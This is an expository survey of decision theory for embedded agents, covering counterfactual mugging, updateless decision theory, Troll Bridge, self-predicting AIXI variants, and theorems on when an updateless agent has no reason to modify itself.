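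Alice sees a Low card. If she shows it, Bob says p = 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. But if Alice always shows Low cards, Bob will assume a hidden card is High. She would then lose $1 with a High card, whether or not she showed it. Her average loss would be ½ × $0 + ½ × $1 = 50 cents.

If she hides every card, Bob learns nothing from her silence, so he says p = ½ and she loses 25 cents each time. A policy of hiding Low cards therefore costs her 25 cents when the card is Low and saves her 75 cents when it is High. Before the deal, she would want to commit visibly to hiding whatever she gets.

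But Alice decides after the deal. Her card is Low, she will not play again, and she would have saved the 75 cents only if her card had been High. If she counts only what can still happen, she shows the card. If she always reasons this way, she can never keep a High card secret.

Garrabrant had described the same pattern in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. People with no secret sometimes refuse to say they have none, and accept a social penalty for refusing, because otherwise their refusal would reveal when they did have one. Garrabrant adds that poker is all about this.

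The argument depends on how Bob forms his estimate. If he reasons about Alice specifically, her policy for Low cards affects what he thinks when she hides a High one. If he goes only by how other players behave, his estimate doesn't depend on her policy, so she can show a Low card without making a High one easier to guess. Alice therefore has to know how much logical control she has over Bob's reasoning, a question the chapter could not answer for near-copies.

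### Counterfactual mugging

The card game is equivalent to an older puzzle called counterfactual mugging. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a version with small stakes. Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives the agent $100 if so. The agent knows all of this, and the coin has landed heads.

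Before the coin toss, an agent that would pay has an expected gain of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, compared with nothing for an agent that would refuse. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so CDT and EDT both refuse. Alice with a Low card is in the position of the agent facing Omega's request. Hiding the card corresponds to paying, a High card corresponds to tails, and Bob's reasoning about Alice corresponds to Omega's prediction.

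Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) uses $100 and $10,000, so the expected gain from paying is $4,950. Nesov set conditions that rule out the easy solutions. The agent can't sign a contract in advance, because it first hears of the game after the coin has landed. It will never meet Omega again, and there is no parallel world in which the coin landed the other way and somebody collects the $10,000.

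Readers of Nesov's post disagreed about whether to pay. One asked others to imagine that the coin had landed the other way, and that Omega had said it would have given them $10,000 if it had not predicted that they would refuse to pay. Anyone who heard this would wish to be the sort of person who pays. Another answered that the coin has already landed, so paying now does not raise the chance of getting $10,000. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about whether to judge the choice from before or after the toss.

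A third reader proposed an everyday version in which a neighbor spends $100 to buy one of the last two tickets in a lottery on someone's behalf. The prize is $10,000, and the ticket loses. Readers who answered thought they would owe the neighbor the $100. But someone pointed out that repaying a neighbor is also an investment in the relationship, which doesn't apply to Omega. The intuition about the neighbor is therefore weak evidence for paying Omega.

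### Two versions of updateless decision theory

UDT judges the choice from before the toss, so it hides the Low card and pays Omega. Demski and colleagues write Wei Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, essentially as follows:

π\*(o) = argmax over a of E( u | π\*(o) = a )

Here o is what the agent has observed, a is an action open to it, u is its utility, and π\* is its policy. The expectation E uses the agent's prior, its probabilities before it observed anything. Most decision theories would first update those probabilities on o, but UDT 1.0 uses o only to determine which part of the policy the agent is deciding. In counterfactual mugging, o is "the coin landed heads and Omega wants $10". The prior still gives tails a probability of one half, so the expected value is $45 for paying and $0 for refusing.

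The formula does not solve the five-and-ten problem, because the agent must still evaluate how good the world is given that it takes action a, the kind of question that caused the trouble there. Demski and colleagues note that "π\*(o) = a" is a sentence the agent uses about itself, roughly "I do a", and that it is neither a contradiction nor a tautology if the agent doesn't already know the details of its policy. UDT specifies which probabilities to use, but it still needs a sound way to judge actions that the agent won't take.

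Dai found that UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second try, and asks it to choose again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

Pressing green both times is best. But the first and second tries are different observations, so UDT 1.0 chooses an action for each one separately, using its prior about what it does on the other. If r is the probability that it presses red on the other try, pressing green is worth $10 × (1 − r) and pressing red is worth $5 × r. Red is therefore better whenever r is above two thirds. An agent that starts with such a belief on both tries will press red twice and collect $5, and its belief will be correct. If the agent weren't told which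 try it was on, the two observations would be identical, so a single choice would cover both and it would press green.

Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

π\* = argmax over π of E( u | π\* = π )

The button example has four policies. Green-green is worth $10, red-red is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so the agent presses green twice regardless of its prior about itself.

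This takes much more computation. With two actions and 30 possible observations, there are more than a billion policies. Demski and Garrabrant think it is not feasible to build a powerful agent that works out all its responses in a single computation, since a realistic agent has to do some new thinking when a situation arises.

### What the earlier self would have to know

Demski and Garrabrant call UDT an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems, including Newcomblike ones, and wonder whether people implicitly do something similar. They object that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation.

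A comment under Nesov's post shows how much the best policy depends on the prior by introducing a second predictor, No-mega, who pays people if they would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet one or the other and, in the small-stakes version, No-mega's reward, like Omega's, is $100. Paying Omega is then the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below 9/29, or about 31%. One reader objected that once Omega has turned up, the agent can forget about No-mega. Another replied that an updateless agent is not supposed to drop such possibilities.

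An updateless agent needs a list of possibilities with a probability for each. An ideal Bayesian agent starts with such a list, but an embedded agent has to be able to think of new possibilities as it goes along. Its earlier self therefore does not know enough to make all its decisions.

Liam Donovan, commenting on the LessWrong post, asked why an agent can't make a general commitment to follow UDT and work out what UDT recommends only when it faces a decision. Demski asked in reply what the agent would then compute. It needs a specific, written-down prior to evaluate everything with. A Bayesian prior has to list all possibilities more explicitly than a logical inductor does, and the real world may not be on the list, in which case the prior lacks a grain of truth. Donovan's proposal lets the agent postpone the calculation, but the agent still needs the prior probabilities that go into it.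 If it meets a possibility that its earlier self never thought of, it has to use what it knows now to make up the earlier self's opinion, and UDT was meant to keep that knowledge out of the decision.

Logical facts cause similar trouble. In a version of counterfactual mugging on LessWrong, Omega's behavior depends on whether the 10,000th digit of pi is odd or even, instead of on a coin flip. An agent that has not calculated the digit might give each case a probability of one half, and would want to commit to paying. A standard Bayesian agent's prior already contains every logical truth, including this digit. If the digit leads Omega to ask for money, this agent sees no chance of a reward and refuses. What the earlier self would have wanted therefore depends on how much it had already worked out.

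In a 2017 post, Garrabrant turns this into a problem for logical inductors and calls it "no updatelessness for computations". An agent again chooses between the 5 and the 10. The agent also learns a bit b, equally likely to be 0 or 1, well before a predictor does. The predictor is otherwise far more powerful, and it knows exactly what the agent would do if told either value of b. If b is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would take the 5 if b were 0. If b is 0, the prediction makes no difference to the agent.

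The best policy is to take the 5 when b is 0 and the 10 when b is 1. This gives up $5 in half the cases to earn the large reward in the other half. Garrabrant's agent takes the 10 almost always. When b is 0, it has no reason to care about the prediction. When b is 1, it does care, but it cannot control what it would have done if b had been 0. The predictor is powerful enough to foresee when the agent will explore, so exploration does not cause this failure.

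Before it learns b, an agent that expects to take the 10 either way might want to commit itself to taking the 5. It would then prefer a different decision theory from its own, which Garrabrant considers a bad sign for any decision theory, even if it happens only in hypothetical cases.

A Bayesian agent could use UDT to avoid the problem by going back to its prior about b and choosing a rule that assigns an action to each value. A logical inductor's beliefs do not have the form of a prior updated on evidence, so it has no prior to go back to. Garrabrant mentions an earlier attempt to supply one, called universal inductors, and says it does not work for this purpose. Demski and Garrabrant call combining UDT with uncertainty about logical facts "logical updatelessness" and list it among the major open problems in decision theory.

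## From 2019 to 2026: tests and repairs of the chapter's ideas

The proof-based agent that takes the action with the highest provable payoff gets the five-and-ten problem right. In 2019 Demski wrote up *Troll Bridge*, a puzzle in which this agent still reaches a strange conclusion about the action it rejects. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

### Troll Bridge

An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can also wade through the stream. In the formal version, wading has a utility of 0. Crossing has a utility of +10 if the agent's formal system, Peano arithmetic, is consistent, and −10 if it is inconsistent. The agent wades unless it has proved that crossing has a high enough utility.

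The agent could prove what the better action paid in the problem with the two bills, but it can't at the bridge, because it would need to prove that its own system is consistent. This allows an argument that uses Löb's theorem. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and suppose B has a proof.

1. Suppose the agent crosses. It does so only after proving that crossing pays 0 or 10.
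2. It has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, which together imply that it does not cross. But the system can also retrace the agent's steps and prove that it does cross, so the system is inconsistent.
3. If the system is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
4. So if the agent crosses, it gets −10, which is what B states.

So if B is provable, B is true. The system can carry out this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves B, and the agent wades.

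Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded, when it ought to be unsure. The agent also reasons as though it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing the bridge. He does not object to its choice to wade, since an agent that acts only on proof can't know that the bridge is safe.

Demski calls the puzzle "the real smoking lesion". In both this puzzle and the smoking lesion problem, a hidden defect would push the agent toward an action and also cause harm, so the agent avoids the action because taking it would be a sign of the defect. Demski concludes that proof-based agents resemble EDT agents, because they add "I cross" to what they know, as if they had observed it, and look at what follows.

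A commenter called Stuart pointed out that the proof depends on what the agent does by default. Demski replied that one can change the troll to match the agent, and that an agent that acts sensibly only with certain defaults is worrying anyway.

### Refusing a good bet

The version with probabilities is harder to excuse. This agent assigns probability 0 to anything it can refute, and it follows a form of the chicken rule that makes it cross if it assigns probability 0 to crossing. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and wades if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the chicken rule made the agent cross.

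Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It is certain of whatever it can prove, so it expects a worse outcome from crossing than from wading. If it crosses anyway, it must be because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. The claim is therefore true if it is provable, and Löb's theorem again implies that it is provable.

The size of the loss makes no difference to this argument. Demski notes that the agent would still refuse to cross if the payoff from an explosion were only −0.000001. An agent that gave probability p to crossing safely would expect 10p − 0.000001(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above about one in ten million. But Demski's agent is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed. The agent only has to respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one; it doesn't have to know every logical consequence of its beliefs.

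Exploration doesn't help, because crossing at random is also a dumb reason and the troll can punish it. Demski considers ε-exploration similar to the chicken rule, which has an agent take an action if it has proved that it won't. A small change gives a rule to take the action when its probability is zero, another gives a rule to take it when that probability is below ε, and a third gives a rule to take it at random with probability ε. An exploring agent that uses a logical inductor could cross safely for a long time, earning 10 on each trip, and then find the proof and stop crossing.

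A simple trial-and-error learner that does no logical reasoning can also fail to cross, since every exploratory crossing ends in an explosion. But it crosses if it starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, whereas the logical agent ends up refusing to cross, whatever it believed at the start.

Demski's dilemma is that agents need the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, but the rule lets in another bad proof by Löb's theorem. Dropping the rule would bring back the spurious proofs, which are much more common, unless something else blocked them, perhaps a full theory of counterlogicals. Demski also considers the possibility that Troll Bridge is too hard and that agents will remain vulnerable to it.

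### Is the agent wrong?

One reader thought the agent's reasoning looked sane when paraphrased. In this version, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved that it is consistent, which would mean that it is inconsistent, and the bridge would blow up. Demski accepted the paraphrase and conceded that the reasoning is not obviously pathological, but he did not find it obviously sane either.

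Demski compared the agent to a chess player who sees that putting the queen in danger forces checkmate in four moves. The player rejects the move, reasoning that only poor players endanger their queen and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. He argued that the player should work out where the move leads before deciding that it is foolish.

The reader answered that someone whose skill varies from day to day has good reason to avoid moves that only work for a player in good form. Demski agreed, and admitted that he had no natural example of the circular version. He also allowed that the proof-based agent might be reasoning sanely, since it could never know that crossing was safe and would take the risk only if something had gone wrong. He would not extend this to the probabilistic agent, which could cross as a calculated risk and has no independent reason to think that crossing is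 foolish. This distinction is a good one, because giving up a likely gain of 10 to avoid losing a millionth is hard to describe as caution.

Forbidding agents to draw conclusions from their own crossing would also rule out an argument that looks good. A commenter imagined a bridge that is safe if and only if there is a proof that it is safe. An agent can reason that if it crosses, it must have proved the bridge safe, so the bridge is safe.

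### Doing without counterlogicals

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in 2020 against waiting for a theory of counterlogicals, because reasoning about an impossible world eventually runs into a contradiction. Taylor described two alternatives. Under "counterfactual nonrealism", there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise, only the agent's uncertainty before it chooses. Taylor granted that this view probably needs the chicken rule and therefore has trouble with Troll Bridge. Under "policy-dependent source code", which Taylor preferred, a robot that had acted differently would have had different source code, so the imagined world is odd but possible. Demski objected that this world might be odd in misleading ways. A program that takes the $5 after long experience of the two bills might exist only in a very strange world, where taking the $5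 might lead to $100. Taylor later wrote that policy-dependent source code works less well than it seemed in 2020.

In that discussion, Demski suggested treating conditional probability as a basic notion instead of defining it as P(o and a) divided by P(a). He claimed that an EDT-like agent could then avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. In 2023 Wei Dai's list of open questions about UDT still included how to define counterfactuals about logical facts and how to make an agent updateless about such facts.

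### Agents that predict their own actions

Two papers from 2025 also start from the agent's uncertainty about what it will do. They study what happens if the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else.

The most direct version is the variant of AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI. It predicts its own actions by the same rules it uses for its observations and rewards. When it considers an action, the programs that predicted that action gain weight, which makes it a form of EDT. Its choices are too hard for any program on its own list to compute, so Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary pick the actions.

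In the world where the reward repeats the last action, the adversary can make joint AIXI's probability for the whole run of true rewards shrink toward zero, while ordinary AIXI's probability for the same run never falls below a fixed positive amount. Some programs stop producing output, so joint AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 restores learning in deterministic worlds, where joint AIXI's probability for the true next percept then approaches 1, whatever actions the adversary picks. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to worlds that involve chance, but leave the question open.

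*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, builds on Demski and Garrabrant's paper. It defines a "universe" as a rule that generates both the agent's actions and the observations that follow. The agent gives each universe a probability and updates on its own actions as well as its observations. It evaluates an action by working out what to expect given that it takes that action. If similar agents tend to cooperate in the universes where it cooperates, its own cooperation is evidence that they will too. The agent therefore chooses much as an EDT agent would.

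In their example, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Neither knows that they are identical. Each assigns probability α to the other being a copy of itself, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from a wide range of policies.

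Cooperating is worth 1 more than defecting if the other agent is a copy, and 1 less if it is independent. So an agent cooperates once it thinks the other is probably a copy. Both may defect at first, but each round in which their moves match makes them more confident that they are copies. Let α be the prior probability that the other agent is a copy, and m the prior probability that an independent policy would defect forever against a defector. If α is greater than m/(1 + m), both agents eventually switch to cooperating permanently. Otherwise they defect forever. If m is 10%, for example, α has to be above about 9% for them to cooperate.

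The 2018 chapter had no way to measure how alike two agents are. Meulemans and colleagues propose the following quantity for an agent with policy π in an environment ν, where w is the agent's prior:

log [ w(π, ν) / ( w(π) × w(ν) ) ]

It is zero if the policy and the environment are independent under the prior, and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. They argue that a preference for simple universes favors such links, since describing two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing two different ones. But the quantity measures what the agent believes about similarity, which can change with the prior, so an agent that doubts it has a twin will still defect against one.

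### What the agents converge to

The agents' predictions are certain to become accurate only if the prior has a grain of truth. That condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, and the agent's policy depends on its list of possible universes. Adding a universe with that policy to the list can change the agent's beliefs, and therefore its policy. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this circularity with an imaginary oracle that answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. It avoids paradoxes by giving some of its answers at random. No computer can run these agents. They must also all share one oracle, so part of their agreement comes from the setup.

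If the condition holds in a repeated game whose players see every move and know their own payoffs, the agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs match what happens. The match is approximate at any finite time but becomes arbitrarily close as play continues. Mutual cooperation between twins can be such an equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, because a Nash player holds the other's policy fixed when considering a change to its own.

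Beliefs that match what happens can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. Meulemans and colleagues require the prior to give every action positive probability after every history, which avoids dividing by zero. They call this a "grain of uncertainty". Including one universe in which everything is random is enough to provide it. But the probability of an action may shrink toward zero as the agent learns, so they define the agent's beliefs in the limit through a series of models that all give the action positive probability.

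For the twins, they use models in which both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. However small ε is, defecting implies that the twin defects too, so the agent cooperates. But the models could instead assign probability ε to the case in which only the agent defects. Defecting would then seem to yield 3, and cooperating would no longer be the best choice. As Demski and Garrabrant had warned, a small probability avoids the 0/0, but the resulting number may be no better than an undefined one.

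False beliefs about untaken actions can also last forever. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any environment whose rewards the agents have to learn, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. An agent may think that any departure from its habits would be catastrophic, and so never find out otherwise. It could take the $5 every day because of this belief, which is a spurious counterfactual that doesn't involve proofs.

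Self-prediction can make the problem worse, because the agent can treat a departure from habit as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. The agent in the cosmic-ray example made a similar inference when it treated turning right as a sign of damage. Meulemans and colleagues hope to adapt active exploration methods such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if it were true. For older, dualistic agents, such methods can guarantee that behavior eventually becomes optimal. But they can also leave the agent unable to affect anything, which is compatible with the guarantee because every policy is then optimal.

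Meulemans and colleagues propose replacing counterlogicals with self-prediction. This gives the agent something well defined to calculate, but the quality of its estimates for actions it doesn't take depends on the prior.

### When UDT has no reason to modify itself

Garrabrant had considered it a bad sign if an agent would rather follow a different decision theory. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem, since a CDT agent would want to turn itself into a one-boxer before the predictor examines it. UDT ought to pass, because it already does what it would have committed to. But in August 2024, Demski wrote in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that he knew of no theorem showing this. He and colleagues sketched proofs of two such theorems in March 2025.

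Both theorems concern actions by which an agent rewrites some of its own choices, such as a robot altering its circuits with a soldering iron. Each of these actions has a sham version that looks identical from outside but leaves the agent's choices unchanged. Any policy that uses self-modification therefore has a counterpart that behaves the same way without it. The fairness assumption is that a policy and its counterpart have the same expected utility.

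The idea behind this assumption is that the world may punish agents for what they do but not for how they think. It may punish an agent for walking east, since the agent can walk in another direction, but not for running on a particular kind of processor. By that standard, the troll in the probabilistic version of Troll Bridge is unfair, because it punishes the agent for its reason for crossing.

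For UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, the theorem requires only fairness. Every self-modifying policy has an equally good counterpart that doesn't self-modify, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 settles everything in advance with a single calculation. A realistic agent has to trust a later self whose choices it can't yet predict, which UDT 1.1 never has to do.

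UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, without knowing exactly what it will do elsewhere. But it can fail to coordinate with itself, as when it presses the red button twice because it expects to. An agent that foresaw this failure would have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1. Demski and colleagues therefore add a coordination assumption. If a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent must also judge each action in that policy to be at least as good as the one it would take. The red-button agent violates this assumption because it rates pressing green twice above pressing red twice, yet rates red above green on each press.

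Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Fairness makes the counterpart policy as good as the agent's own, and coordination then makes the counterpart's action at least as good as the self-modifying one.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this theorem either, because the agent's trust in itself depends almost entirely on coordination, the assumption that it thinks its own decisions are good. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and try narrower ones. One of these, "Faith in Joint Argmax", is roughly that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving a second choice to its own later calculation as by fixing both choices now.

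### Work on UDT up to 2026

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to that work, weakens this assumption by allowing the later calculation to fall short, provided that the average shortfall disappears as the agent learns. It also replaces the requirement that the agent already know every logical consequence of its beliefs with a single condition on how it assigns probabilities. In *Coherent Care*, Demski says he has many ideas for his next theorem of this kind and has trouble narrowing them down. He still thinks UDT has strong appeal, but he does not argue that it is the perfect decision theory.

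An agent that doesn't want to change its decision theory can still be stuck with a bad prior. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference page that Demski last edited in May 2026, gives the objection that UDT "in some senses, does not learn", because it keeps evaluating actions with its original probabilities. The proposed compromise is to let some of those probabilities change without fully updating on the evidence. This might help an agent that encounters a possibility it hadn't considered before. It also requires a rule for which changes to allow, because an agent that updated on the result of Omega's coin flip would no longer pay.
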